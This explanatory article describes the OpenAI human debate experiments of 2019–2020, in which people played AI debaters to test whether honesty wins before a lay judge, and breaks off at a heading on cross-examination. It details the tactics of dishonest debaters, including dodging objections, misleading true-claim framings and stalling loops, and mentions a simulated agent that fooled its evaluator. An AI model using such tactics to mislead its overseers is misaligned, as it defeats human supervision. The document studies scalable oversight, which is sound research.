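# How human debate experiments at OpenAI revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, 2019–2020

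## What is AI safety via debate, and why test it with people?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at the AI company OpenAI. In 2019 and 2020, a small group there tested it with people in every role, looking for rules under which the truthful side would reliably win. Changes to the rules stopped one dishonest trick after another, until the group encountered arguments that both sides knew were wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

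### The supervision problem

A machine learning system improves through feedback. In Go, the feedback comes from the rules, which determine who won. For other tasks, a person can show the system what to do, as when labelling a photograph, or can at least tell a good attempt from a bad one. For example, people can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, even though few of them could work out the motor commands for it.

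For some tasks, no single person can take in enough of the work to judge it, except perhaps by waiting years to see how it turns out, which is far too slow for training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as examples.

A supervisor can judge answers by how good they look. *Writeup*, the February 2020 account of the human experiments by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, argues that if someone who knows no physics pays a physicist on this basis, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers. It adds that a layperson's ratings would work no better for an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics. It also cites a case that had already occurred at OpenAI, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong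 behaviour because it looked like the right one in the two-dimensional video clip shown to the human evaluator.

### How a debate works

In the 2018 version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The two debaters can be copies of a single model playing against itself, which is how the strongest Go programs learned. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. People don't have to read every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts.

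Neither debater is told to lie, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would push both towards honesty, because a debater who makes a false statement gives the opponent something to attack. This depends on their explicit claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regarded as a question for experiments.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins, and the judge decides without hearing about beaches, jet lag or the price of flights.

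One remark about passports can decide a debate about where to go on holiday. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers on the human experiments, agreed in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a single transcript is not convincing on its own. It counts as evidence only if the losing side was playing well and would have raised a better objection if there had been one.

### Why one path can vouch for a whole tree

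The exchange about passports is part of a much larger argument tree, which consists of a claim, the sub-claims that support it, the sub-claims that support those, and so on down to leaves simple enough for the judge to check. Here the main claim is that Bali is the best choice. It depends on whether the traveller would enjoy Bali more than the alternatives, can afford it, and can get there on the chosen date. Getting there on that date depends on a seat on a plane and a valid passport. Having the passport depends on the expedited service taking two weeks and the trip being more than two weeks away, which anyone can check with a website and a calendar.

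For a hard question, the tree would be far too big to read. If every claim rests on two sub-claims and the tree runs twenty levels deep, it has more than a million leaves. A debate that follows one path from top to bottom takes twenty choices and ends at one leaf.

Suppose the claim at the top is false. If its two sub-claims would together establish it, at least one of them must be false, and an opponent who knows which one can challenge it. The challenged sub-claim has supports of its own, and again at least one must be false. After twenty challenges, the judge reaches a false leaf that is small enough to recognise as false. If a debater instead offers true sub-claims that don't establish the conclusion, the opponent can attack the inference. If the top claim is true and its defender has built the tree honestly, no path the opponent chooses will lead to a mistake. So when a capable and hostile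 opponent chooses a path and it ends at a true leaf, the judge has evidence that the million leaves nobody checked are also true.

Barnes and colleagues give a small example with prime numbers. One debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. The debater has to place the extra prime in one half of the range and chooses the lower half, claiming 5 primes up to 10. The opponent knows that there are 4 and challenges that half. The first debater then has to claim 2 primes between 5 and 10. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and can give a verdict without counting the primes up to 20.

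### The PSPACE result and its assumption

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to make this reasoning exact. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

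A judge working alone can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater may supply a piece of evidence x, the judge only has to check it, and the question becomes whether some x exists for which H(q, x) comes out as yes. Those problems form the class NP. A completed sudoku is the usual illustration, hard to find and easy to verify. Now let an opponent reply with y. The first debater wins if

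∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes,

that is, if there is an opening statement to which every possible reply fails. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the whole of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem in the 2018 paper is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

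PSPACE is a very large class of problems. It includes deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play and counting the primes up to 10^100. No machine could test that many numbers one by one, but a debate that halves the disputed range each round reaches a single number in about 330 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. Barnes and her colleagues later extended the result to a larger class, NEXP, by adding a rule for questioning opponents.

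All this describes optimal play, and the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power to achieve it. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater must know the true count in every interval to tell which half to challenge. If the tree has twenty levels and only one false leaf, an honest debater who has to guess at each fork will reach that leaf about once in a million debates. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the complexity results were only analogies and that they did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They listed the unlimited debaters among the simplifications that better theory should remove.

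Irving returned to the difficulty in an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). In the slides, a debater called Alice claims that there are no black swans, because otherwise her opponent Bob could find one. Bob replies that he can't find one but that they may still exist. On the PSPACE picture Alice should win, but Irving wrote that for some questions "that's nonsense". Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is good at searching, and the judge may have no way to tell whether he is. In their December 2020 report, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain why the group had gone ahead anyway. They had never assumed that real debaters would have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that a capable model would represent a problem cleverly enough to go straight to the flaw in an argument that would be exponentially long if written out in human terms. By the time they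 wrote the report, they thought this hope had been too optimistic.

### Amplification and factored cognition

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who splits a question into parts and gives the parts to copies of an earlier version of the model. With the holiday question, one copy might look up flight prices while another compares climates. At first the copies are useless and the person does everything. The model learns to reproduce the person's simplest answers, which makes it a slightly better assistant. With its help, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns to reproduce those answers too. Christiano and colleagues got the procedure to work on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between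 two points in a network. A hand-written program, not a person, split up the puzzles, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up the questions that matter.

Both proposals require that hard thinking can be broken into small pieces. Thinking organised this way is called factored cognition. Ought, a research organisation that wanted to apply machine learning to deliberation, introduces it on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. Ought asked what, if anything, would remain out of reach. The factored cognition hypothesis is that many small steps, each understandable to a person, are enough to answer hard questions. Debate relies on a similar assumption, because a judge who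 sees only one small step can rule on the whole argument only if the argument can be broken into such steps.

### Why people could stand in for AI systems

The 2018 paper contained one experiment with machines, on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not. The result is encouraging, but these debaters could only reveal real pixels, while debaters using words can lie about almost anything. Amodei and Irving wrote in OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that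 the language models of the day were not good enough for debates in words.

It was also unclear how well people would judge debates. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a system trained to persuade them might learn to exploit that. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suspected that debate would correct a judge's errors above a certain level of judging ability and magnify them below it. They called this an intuition and did not know whether people were above or below that level. Researchers could investigate without waiting for better AI by having two people debate in front of a third. This resembled the "Wizard of Oz" technique, long used in research on human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the machine, except that the debaters would not be hidden. The human debate work grew out of the paper, published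 on 19 February 2019, which called for social scientists to design such experiments. OpenAI announced with it that the company planned to hire some full time.

The experimenters wanted to imitate an AI system that outthinks its supervisor, so they needed debaters with some advantage over the judge, and knowledge was the easiest advantage to arrange. Two experts in a subject would debate before a lay judge, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The original game doesn't require anyone to lie, but the experiment assigned one side a wrong answer because people tend to tell the truth, and if both debaters did so, it couldn't test whether lying wins. If the honest debater beats every liar, a system trained to win should learn to be honest.

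Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge who watched the whole exchange picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the mistake because he couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. They also worried that human liars are too easy to catch. People hesitate when they invent details under time pressure, and an AI system might not. Experts also mostly have practice in telling the truth about their field, and little in building a consistent false account.

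These weaknesses make a good result with people hard to interpret, and Barnes and colleagues conceded that rules that worked with human debaters might still fail with superhuman ones. A bad result is easier to apply to AI. If nobody can find a way to reward a physicist for giving a layperson correct answers, training an AI system with superhuman expertise by the same means will probably be difficult too. Debate was also more practical to start with than amplification. Barnes told Filan that acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, because none of them can know what the others have seen, whereas a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

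### The researchers

In 2019 OpenAI divided its safety research among four teams. Irving described the task of one team, Reflection, as learning what people want by asking them questions and getting answers they would still endorse after thinking it over. The debate experiments were part of the team's "Reflection-Humans" work, and those reported in February 2020 were done in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues name Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving as the main researchers. Irving had come up with debate and Christiano with amplification. Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 before going to OpenAI, according to Filan (2021). Barnes had been research assistant to Shane Legg, the chief scientist of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Contractors also took part in the debates. Barnes and Christiano were the researchers for the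 December 2020 report. William Saunders built the web interface, Joe Collman helped work out the rules, and four others took part in many of the debates and helped think through the problems that came up.

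## How were the debates run, and what would have counted as success?

From mid-2019 to late 2020, the group kept the same basic setup, in which an honest expert and a dishonest one argued before a lay judge, but changed almost everything else. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, and called it fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models and tried to win.

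### The first design

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a simpler game that came before the expert debates. On a prototype website, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge could not. The debaters argued about which animal it was, drawing rectangles to show where they said an ear was. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate they could not lie about. The honest player usually won informal games by forcing the disagreement into smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But a judge could also expose the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which has nothing to do with the quality of the debate. Irving and Askell were therefore wary of running a full version without more careful design.

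In the third quarter of 2019, the group planned a fairly conventional study in which expert debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, about three sentences. The researchers would then show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often judges chose the right answer before reading anything. The harder one was how often they chose it after reading a single explanation, which might defend either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

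Beating the easier baseline would not have proved much, since almost any expert explanation might help a lay reader. The harder baseline tests whether a second debater adds anything. Later researchers used a similar comparison, which they call consultancy. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk, describes human experiments at New York University in which researchers hired half of the university's debate team to argue about a story the judge could not read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. The speaker presents this as the first result to use the consultancy baseline, although the OpenAI group had planned something close to it in 2019.

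### Why the group dropped it

According to Barnes and colleagues, the workers tried to finish tasks as fast as possible, and it was hard to get good data from them even after screening for smart ones. The researchers also thought that judges and debaters might need to interact more, so they switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. This removed some protection against accidental clues. Irving and Askell had suggested showing judges only completed transcripts because a live exchange can give a human liar away.

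If anything, the new judges should have found the task easier, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

This made it hard to keep blaming the judges. In theory, the honest debater wins by steering the debate to the flaw in the other side's argument, but in these debates the dishonest debater could often evade an objection and draw attention elsewhere. The researchers already expected to replace the procedure, so there was little reason to measure its performance precisely with a large statistical study.

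### A threshold in place of baselines

The new target was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. The experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Because one debater always defended the correct answer, the judges' accuracy equaled the honest debater's win rate, and a judge who guessed would score 50%.

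In principle, a much lower win rate would be enough. Barnes and colleagues point out that honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers it more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. But winning 60% of debates against the liars recruited for an experiment doesn't establish this, because a better liar might still win most debates. Training an AI system to win amounts to a long search for that better liar. A rate above 90% at least leaves more room for error.

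A threshold was also much quicker to test. A researcher needs about 1,500 judgements on each side of the comparison to distinguish an accuracy of 65% from one of 60% with the usual statistical confidence. But if a set of rules produces the right verdict 90% of the time, the honest debater will lose three or more debates out of five less than 1% of the time, so a few losses are enough reason for the researchers to reconsider the rules.

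The second half of the target is harder to defend as a measurement. The people who designed and played the game decided whether dishonesty "feels" disadvantaged, and neither of the group's write-ups gives win rates that an outsider could compare with their impression. But this part of the target was meant to capture whether lying gives a debater an advantage, which accuracy alone can miss. Researchers still disagree about how to measure this. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong metric for evaluating scalable oversight methods as tools for alignment, and proposes one based on the difference between agents' scores.

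The February 2020 instructions told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled. A debater caught in a clear lie should therefore lose, and any claim that both debaters accepted could count as true. Judges could then look for lies, which is usually easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments about unfamiliar physics. The experiments were designed so that the assumption was correct, but when models are trained to debate, both might lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this would not change which strategy was best. They worried, however, that if a judge rewards only complete honesty, a model gets no credit for becoming somewhat less dishonest and might never learn to be honest.

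### The research loop

By the last quarter of 2019, the group had a routine of running debates and looking for failures. When they found one, they tried to describe the problem precisely, using examples from real debates or a theoretical description. They then designed a new rule that fixed it without obviously creating another problem, worked out how people could play by that rule, and ran more debates. If the debates began to work reliably, they planned to try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions, attacks by people inside and outside the group, or a bounty.

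Most of this testing was internal, because the rules still had plenty of failures that were easy to find without recruiting outsiders. Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. The group stayed small later on. The February and December write-ups together name eleven contractors and regular participants besides the researchers.

Barnes and colleagues defined positive and negative results in advance. A positive result would be a debate structure that worked on the hardest questions against the most devious strategies anyone could find. A negative result would ideally be a precise problem showing why debate could not work for some class of questions, but they would also accept a single question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won on it. Barnes told Filan that much of the work was asking whether a failure called for a small rule change or was a fundamental problem.

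The debate process was closer to debugging software than to running a psychology experiment. One well-understood failure is enough to show that a rule can be exploited, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. The process was good at producing such failures, but it was not designed to estimate their frequency.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles on topics from mechanics to relativity. The puzzles require a careful understanding of physical concepts but little calculation.

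The group had also tried questions about a passage of text that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only limited quotes. The New York University experiments later used a similar setup. A judge in this setup lacks information but could understand the passage if given it, whereas a judge of the physics puzzles sees the whole question and still lacks the concepts needed to answer it. Barnes and colleagues gave this as one reason for choosing physics, because they thought debate would eventually have to cope with unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

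They looked for questions with six properties:

- Smart, attentive judges often get the answer wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
- The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well.
- No simple, decisive argument settles it.
- It doesn't need much formal mathematics.
- The debaters can answer it because they understand the problem, and not just because they have seen what happens.
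- For anyone who understands the problem, there is clearly one right answer.

The experimenters needed physics puzzles that judges could not already answer, because otherwise a correct verdict would be no evidence that the debate had helped. They also needed to understand the physics themselves, so that they could follow which claims were false and how the parts of an argument fitted together. A puzzle too hard for smart judges might well be too hard for the experimenters, but they had time to read about the answer and discuss it. They avoided puzzles that depend on a single insight because they were more interested in problems that require combining several strands of reasoning. They kept formal mathematics to a minimum because they were fairly confident that debate would work there, and wanted to study fuzzier kinds of argument.

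The researchers rejected a question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could only have appealed to the video, and the group didn't expect debate to work when an expert's only argument is that something has been observed. Other questions failed because they had no single right answer. The researchers sometimes discovered this only while building the dishonest case, because the wording was loose enough to make the supposedly wrong answer quite reasonable.

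The group generally wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", since a failure on an easy question is easier to diagnose. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had recommended a pool of questions, judges and debaters large enough for statistical significance, but the group ended up with a few favourite puzzles that its debaters knew deeply. That makes sense when looking for flaws in the rules, but it doesn't show whether debates about law or economics would fail in the same ways.

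### The ice cube with an air bubble

One of the example questions is about an ice cube that contains a large air bubble and floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same. Suppose the cube contains 90 grams of ice. A floating object displaces its own weight of liquid, as the University of Illinois Physics Van's *Floating Ice* explains, so the cube displaces 90 grams of water, which has a volume of 90 cubic centimetres. Once melted, the ice is 90 grams of water and fills exactly that space. The bubble makes the cube bigger but adds almost no weight, so the cube floats higher. About 8 cubic centimetres of the cube would stick out of the water without a bubble, and about 28 with a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres.

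The version in *Thinking Physics* has three brim-full baths, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another some unfrozen water and the third an iron railway spike. When the ice melts, the first two baths stay brim-full, but the level in the third falls. While the ice holds it up, a spike weighing 79 grams displaces 79 cubic centimetres of water. Once it sinks, it displaces only its own volume, about 10 cubic centimetres. The book's argument for the air bubble is to imagine moving it to the top of the iceberg and popping it, which leaves an ordinary iceberg of the same weight.

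Even someone who has read that answer can remain unconvinced. In *Icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, on an online physics forum, neorich accepted the answers for the other two baths but made a careful, mistaken argument that the level should fall in this one. Neorich reasoned that air has weight, so the iceberg must displace a little extra water to support the trapped air, which escapes when the ice melts. A bubble of 20 cubic centimetres does contain about 0.024 grams of air. But it also adds 20 cubic centimetres to the part of the iceberg above the water, and the surrounding atmosphere pushes up on that extra volume by the same amount. The two effects cancel as long as the trapped air is no denser than the air outside.

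A lay judge with a few minutes is unlikely to work this out. The honest debater has to explain it in a few hundred characters while an opponent tries to make it sound wrong.

### Better judges and clearer questions in 2020

The group went back to online workers in 2020 and again had trouble finding good judges. Barnes and Christiano report that workers recruited through Positly, a service for finding study participants, judged poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The researchers then added a short screening test and a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate questions. To become a judge, a worker had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one of the easy physics problems wrong.

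Judges had to get a physics problem wrong because they needed to know less than the debaters. The test selected people who read carefully but didn't know physics, although a single mistake on an easy quiz is fairly weak evidence that someone doesn't know the subject.

Debaters were sometimes unsure which answer was correct because they didn't know which simplifications they were meant to make, such as whether to ignore the weight of the air in a bubble or the friction in a pipe. Arguments about this would have been an artefact of the experiment, so the group added a "question-definer", a person whom debaters could ask what the original question meant and whose replies were final. The question-definer knew about as much physics as a judge and could read other puzzles from the same set to see which assumptions were usual, but did not see the debate or the answer.

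### Looking for better liars

In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a public call for people to play the dishonest side. The group had reached the stage of its repeated cycle where it tried to break rules that seemed to be working. Barnes expected the honest debater to win if they understood why their answer was good and had practised a bit, and wanted collaborators who believed the opposite. Barnes also wanted them to be good at physics, very good at argument and deception, ruthless during the debates, and cooperative when working out the rules of the test.

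The researchers now used mainly a few of the harder questions from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, along with some probability and statistics puzzles and paradoxes. They selected judges through Mechanical Turk and gave them five minutes, half the earlier limit, to judge only the final round.

An addition to the post offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months. It offered dishonest debaters no pay, though Barnes asked to hear from people who would take part only for money or prizes. This weakened the test, because the dishonest debaters' skill mattered most and they had the least reason to practise. Barnes planned to begin with a small pilot, mainly to find flaws in the experimental procedure. If the debate rules held up, the group would probably bring in more opponents or offer prizes for dishonest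 wins.

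## How did dishonest debaters win free-form debates, and which rules were added in response?

In the free-text debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, an honest debater could point out a flaw and still fail to get the judge to focus on it. In many debates, both sides just repeated slightly different versions of the most persuasive part of their case.

### Dodging the question

The simplest way for dishonest debaters to protect a bad argument was to ignore questions about it. This did little harm to their chances of winning, because judges found it hard to keep track of which objections were still unanswered. Dishonest debaters could also pretend to misunderstand a question, or complain that it was too vague to answer.

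In a debate about the floating icebergs, the honest debater asked the opponent to imagine ice that had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place, and to say whether the water level would still stay the same after it melted. The correct answer was yes, as with ordinary ice, but giving it would have conceded most of the argument, because an air bubble is close to being an extreme case of uneven density. Answering no would have meant defending a clear mistake.

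The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. They then asked why two of the icebergs had the same answer when their densities were different. Barnes and colleagues describe this as playing for time and trying to take control of the debate, but to a judge who doesn't know the physics, it looks like a sensible request for clarification and a fair challenge. The honest debater had to deal with both in a limited number of characters, and their own question was still unanswered.

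More careful judges would not have solved the problem. Barnes asked Filan to imagine two physicists discussing something the listener doesn't understand at all, each saying the other has made a mistake. The listener can't tell which alleged mistake to examine, however closely they follow the wording. The physicists can tell, and the group's later rules tried to use what the debaters knew.

### True claims in a misleading framework

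Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but pointed to the wrong answer. With the iceberg that contains a bubble, for example, a debater could say that part of the ice sticks out of the water, that the bubble makes it stick out further, and that all of this ice ends up in the bath when it melts. These claims are all true, and they make it sound as if the water level must rise. But the debater has left out that ice shrinks as it melts, so the meltwater only fills the space the iceberg took up below the surface.

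An honest debater can't make progress by attacking such claims one at a time, because none of them is wrong, and instead has to replace the whole way of looking at the problem. Barnes and colleagues thought debates went worse when the dishonest side had made a compelling case and the honest side could only attack it than when the positions were reversed. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried about a similar imbalance between attack and defence that is well known in competitive policy debate. Barnes's group also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage.

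The researchers decided to make the game symmetrical. Both debaters would move at the same time, and each would have to make a positive case and could attack the other's. The judge would then see a good breakdown of the problem next to the misleading one, and the honest debater would not spend the whole debate replying to the dishonest one.

### The February 2020 rules

The group also tried formal styles of argument, advance commitments, and several versions of recursion, in which the next round is entirely about one disputed sub-claim. The February 2020 rules combine recursion with simultaneous moves.

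At the start of a round, one debater is defending a claim and the other is defending an objection to it. A round then has four steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four supporting claims. The argument, together with the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again with 250 characters in total. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
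3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

The debate stops when no challenged objections are left or it reaches the round limit. The judge then decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. The judge can read every round, but uses the earlier ones mainly to understand what the final claim means.

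These rules make evasion much harder. A debater has to concede or challenge every objection, so they can't ignore one and hope that the judge forgets it. A conceded objection still counts against their argument, and a challenged one may decide the entire debate, however persuasive they are about other things.

The February rules didn't specify how to choose between several challenged objections. For the time being, the group let the dishonest debater choose. This was the conservative option, because if the honest debater wins under that rule, they should also win when the choice is fairer. The dishonest debater can avoid disputes that would expose what they want to hide, but an honest debater who understands the problem raises only good objections and challenges only bad ones, so they are on the right side of any dispute the opponent picks. A clever opponent will still pick the dispute that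 is hardest to explain to a lay judge in 250 characters.

When a debate ended early, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted a conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it. The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 95% chance of winning if they concede a trivial objection and a 90% chance if they fight over it. They should concede, even though the judge would have rejected the objection nine times out of ten. What a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on what debaters expect the judge to infer. The researchers had not found a way to resolve this circularity.

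### Nine primes up to 20

In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater claims there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are 8. This example shows how the February rules work when an argument splits neatly into parts.

In the first round, both debaters support their totals by splitting the range at 10, and the honest debater objects to the opponent's claim that the lower half contains 5 primes. If the dishonest debater concedes that it contains only 4, their two halves will add up to 8 instead of the 9 they claimed. So they challenge the objection, and the second round is about the number of primes up to 10.

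The dishonest debater now needs five primes up to 10 and divides the range again, at 5. The lower part really does contain three primes, so they claim two more "between 5 and 10". This wording helps them because it leaves unclear whether the upper part includes 5, which is itself prime. If it does, the upper part contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the two parts don't add up to the total. If the upper part starts after 5, the parts fit together but the upper one contains only 7. The honest debater can attack the structure of the argument in the first case and the count in the second, so they need to know which meaning the opponent intends. To stop debaters from shifting their definitions, the group had added a rule that let them question a saved copy of their opponent. The honest debater does this, and the copy replies that the range starts after 5.

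The third round is about whether that range contains two primes or only one. Neither debater has further objections, so the debate goes to the judge, who finds only one and decides in favour of the honest debater.

The dishonest debater would still have lost if they had chosen a different branch. They could have objected to the honest count for the upper half of the original range by claiming that there are 5 primes from 11 to 20. The honest debater would have challenged the objection, and the dishonest debater could have picked it as the subject of the next round. But they would then have had to find a fifth prime in a range that contains only four.

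### Better answers in place of true claims

By December 2020, the group had reorganised the rounds around questions. Barnes told Filan that the judge sees a question, each debater's answer, and the sub-questions and answers that each has given in support. A debater who disagrees with one of the opponent's supporting answers can propose an alternative, and the judge picks the better answer.

Barnes and Christiano explain that it can be unclear whether a claim counts as true. Their example, a stock one from philosophy, is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence is hardly true, but calling it false seems to suggest that there is a king with hair. A dishonest debater could waste a whole round on this ambiguity. Choosing between "he is bald" and "France has no king" is much easier for a judge. The February rules had already partly taken this approach, since they asked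 whether an objection made a claim more accurate and helpful.

Recursion had also made misleading frameworks harder to attack. If the dishonest debater's claims are all true and the honest debater has to pick one as the next subject, the debate will end at a true claim and the dishonest debater will win. The February rules let the honest debater object to the structure of the argument as a whole. The December rules turned this objection into a question that debaters can argue in every round, namely which answer is better given all of that round's questions and answers. The group called this meta-debate.

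In the iceberg example, the honest debater can accept that the bubble makes the ice stick out further and that all of the ice ends up in the bath. They can then recurse into the standing question, which makes the misleading implication the subject of the next round. There they can argue that neither point shows that the water level rises, because the ice shrinks as it melts.

### Paying to choose the next subject

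The researchers also reconsidered who should choose where to recurse. One option was to let both debaters make a proposal and select one at random. The honest debater would then get a fair share of the choices, but the dishonest debater could now stall by asking the same question again and recursing into it whenever their proposal was selected. The debate might then never reach anything the judge could understand.

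Looping can keep the honest debater from winning, though it doesn't win the debate for the dishonest one. Barnes told Filan that the group worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because debate would be unusable if it always ended in a draw.

The group's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where to recurse. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both are willing, one of them is selected at random. If neither is, the debate ends.

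Both debaters lose the same number of points for each choice, but one who knows where a real error is can earn back more than they lose. Suppose, for illustration, that each choice loses a debater 1 point and exposing a clear error earns 20. An honest debater who knows of an error five levels down can reach it for a loss of 5 points and finish 15 points ahead. If a dishonest debater makes five choices but the other side's argument is sound, they reach only true claims and lose 5 points. Asking the same question ten times loses them 10 points and brings them no closer to exposing an error.

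This also means that the debaters, who know which of two accusations is worth pursuing, make that choice instead of the judge, who could only guess. A debater who keeps pursuing a false accusation loses points by doing so.

The number of points a debater gives up per level has to be small enough for deep arguments. At 1 point per level, an honest debater would gain nothing by pursuing an error twenty levels down for a reward of 20 points, even if they knew where it was. A more serious limit is that an honest debater who knows the opponent's argument contains an error, but not where, has no good reason to expect that giving up points will lead to it. The tactic that the group could not stop puts the honest debater in this position.

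### Scoring probabilities

Honest experts are not always certain, so the December rules had to let debaters give probabilities. But if only winning matters, debaters can gain by overstating their confidence. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's number is closer whenever the claim is true, so they win 98% of the time. A model trained to win as often as possible would learn to overstate its confidence too.

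The group replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts so that people get the best score on average by stating the probability they actually believe. The score measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's forecast over the other's. If the dishonest debater says p and the honest debater says q, the dishonest debater's lead on that claim is

ln(p / q) if the claim is true, and ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)) if it is false.

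With p = 0.9999 and q = 0.98, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, they would expect to gain about 2 points on the 98 true ones and lose about 10.6 on the two false ones, an average loss of about 0.086 per claim. This average loss is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Barnes and Christiano wanted to train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

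The rule imposes large penalties but only rarely, so it is better suited to training a model over many debates than to a small experiment with people. If a debater makes five such claims, all five will be true about 90% of the time, and the overconfident debater will then finish slightly ahead.

Giving a separate probability for each claim can also misrepresent what an honest debater believes. Suppose an honest debater knows there are 8 primes up to 20 but has never counted the two halves separately. The opponent claims there are 5 in the lower half and 4 in the upper half. The honest debater knows these claims can't both be right, since they add up to 9, but doesn't know which is wrong. If they give each claim a probability of 50%, a judge who treats the claims as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true.

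The December rules therefore required debaters to condition their answers. When responding to an opponent's question, each debater assumes that the opponent correctly answered the opponent's own earlier questions. The honest debater still gives the claim about the lower half a 50% chance. But if the lower half had 5 primes, the upper half could have only 3, so the honest debater gives the claim of 4 a probability of zero. Multiplying 50% by zero gives zero, which matches the honest debater's view that the two claims cannot both be true.

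## How did cross-examination deal with ambiguous claims?

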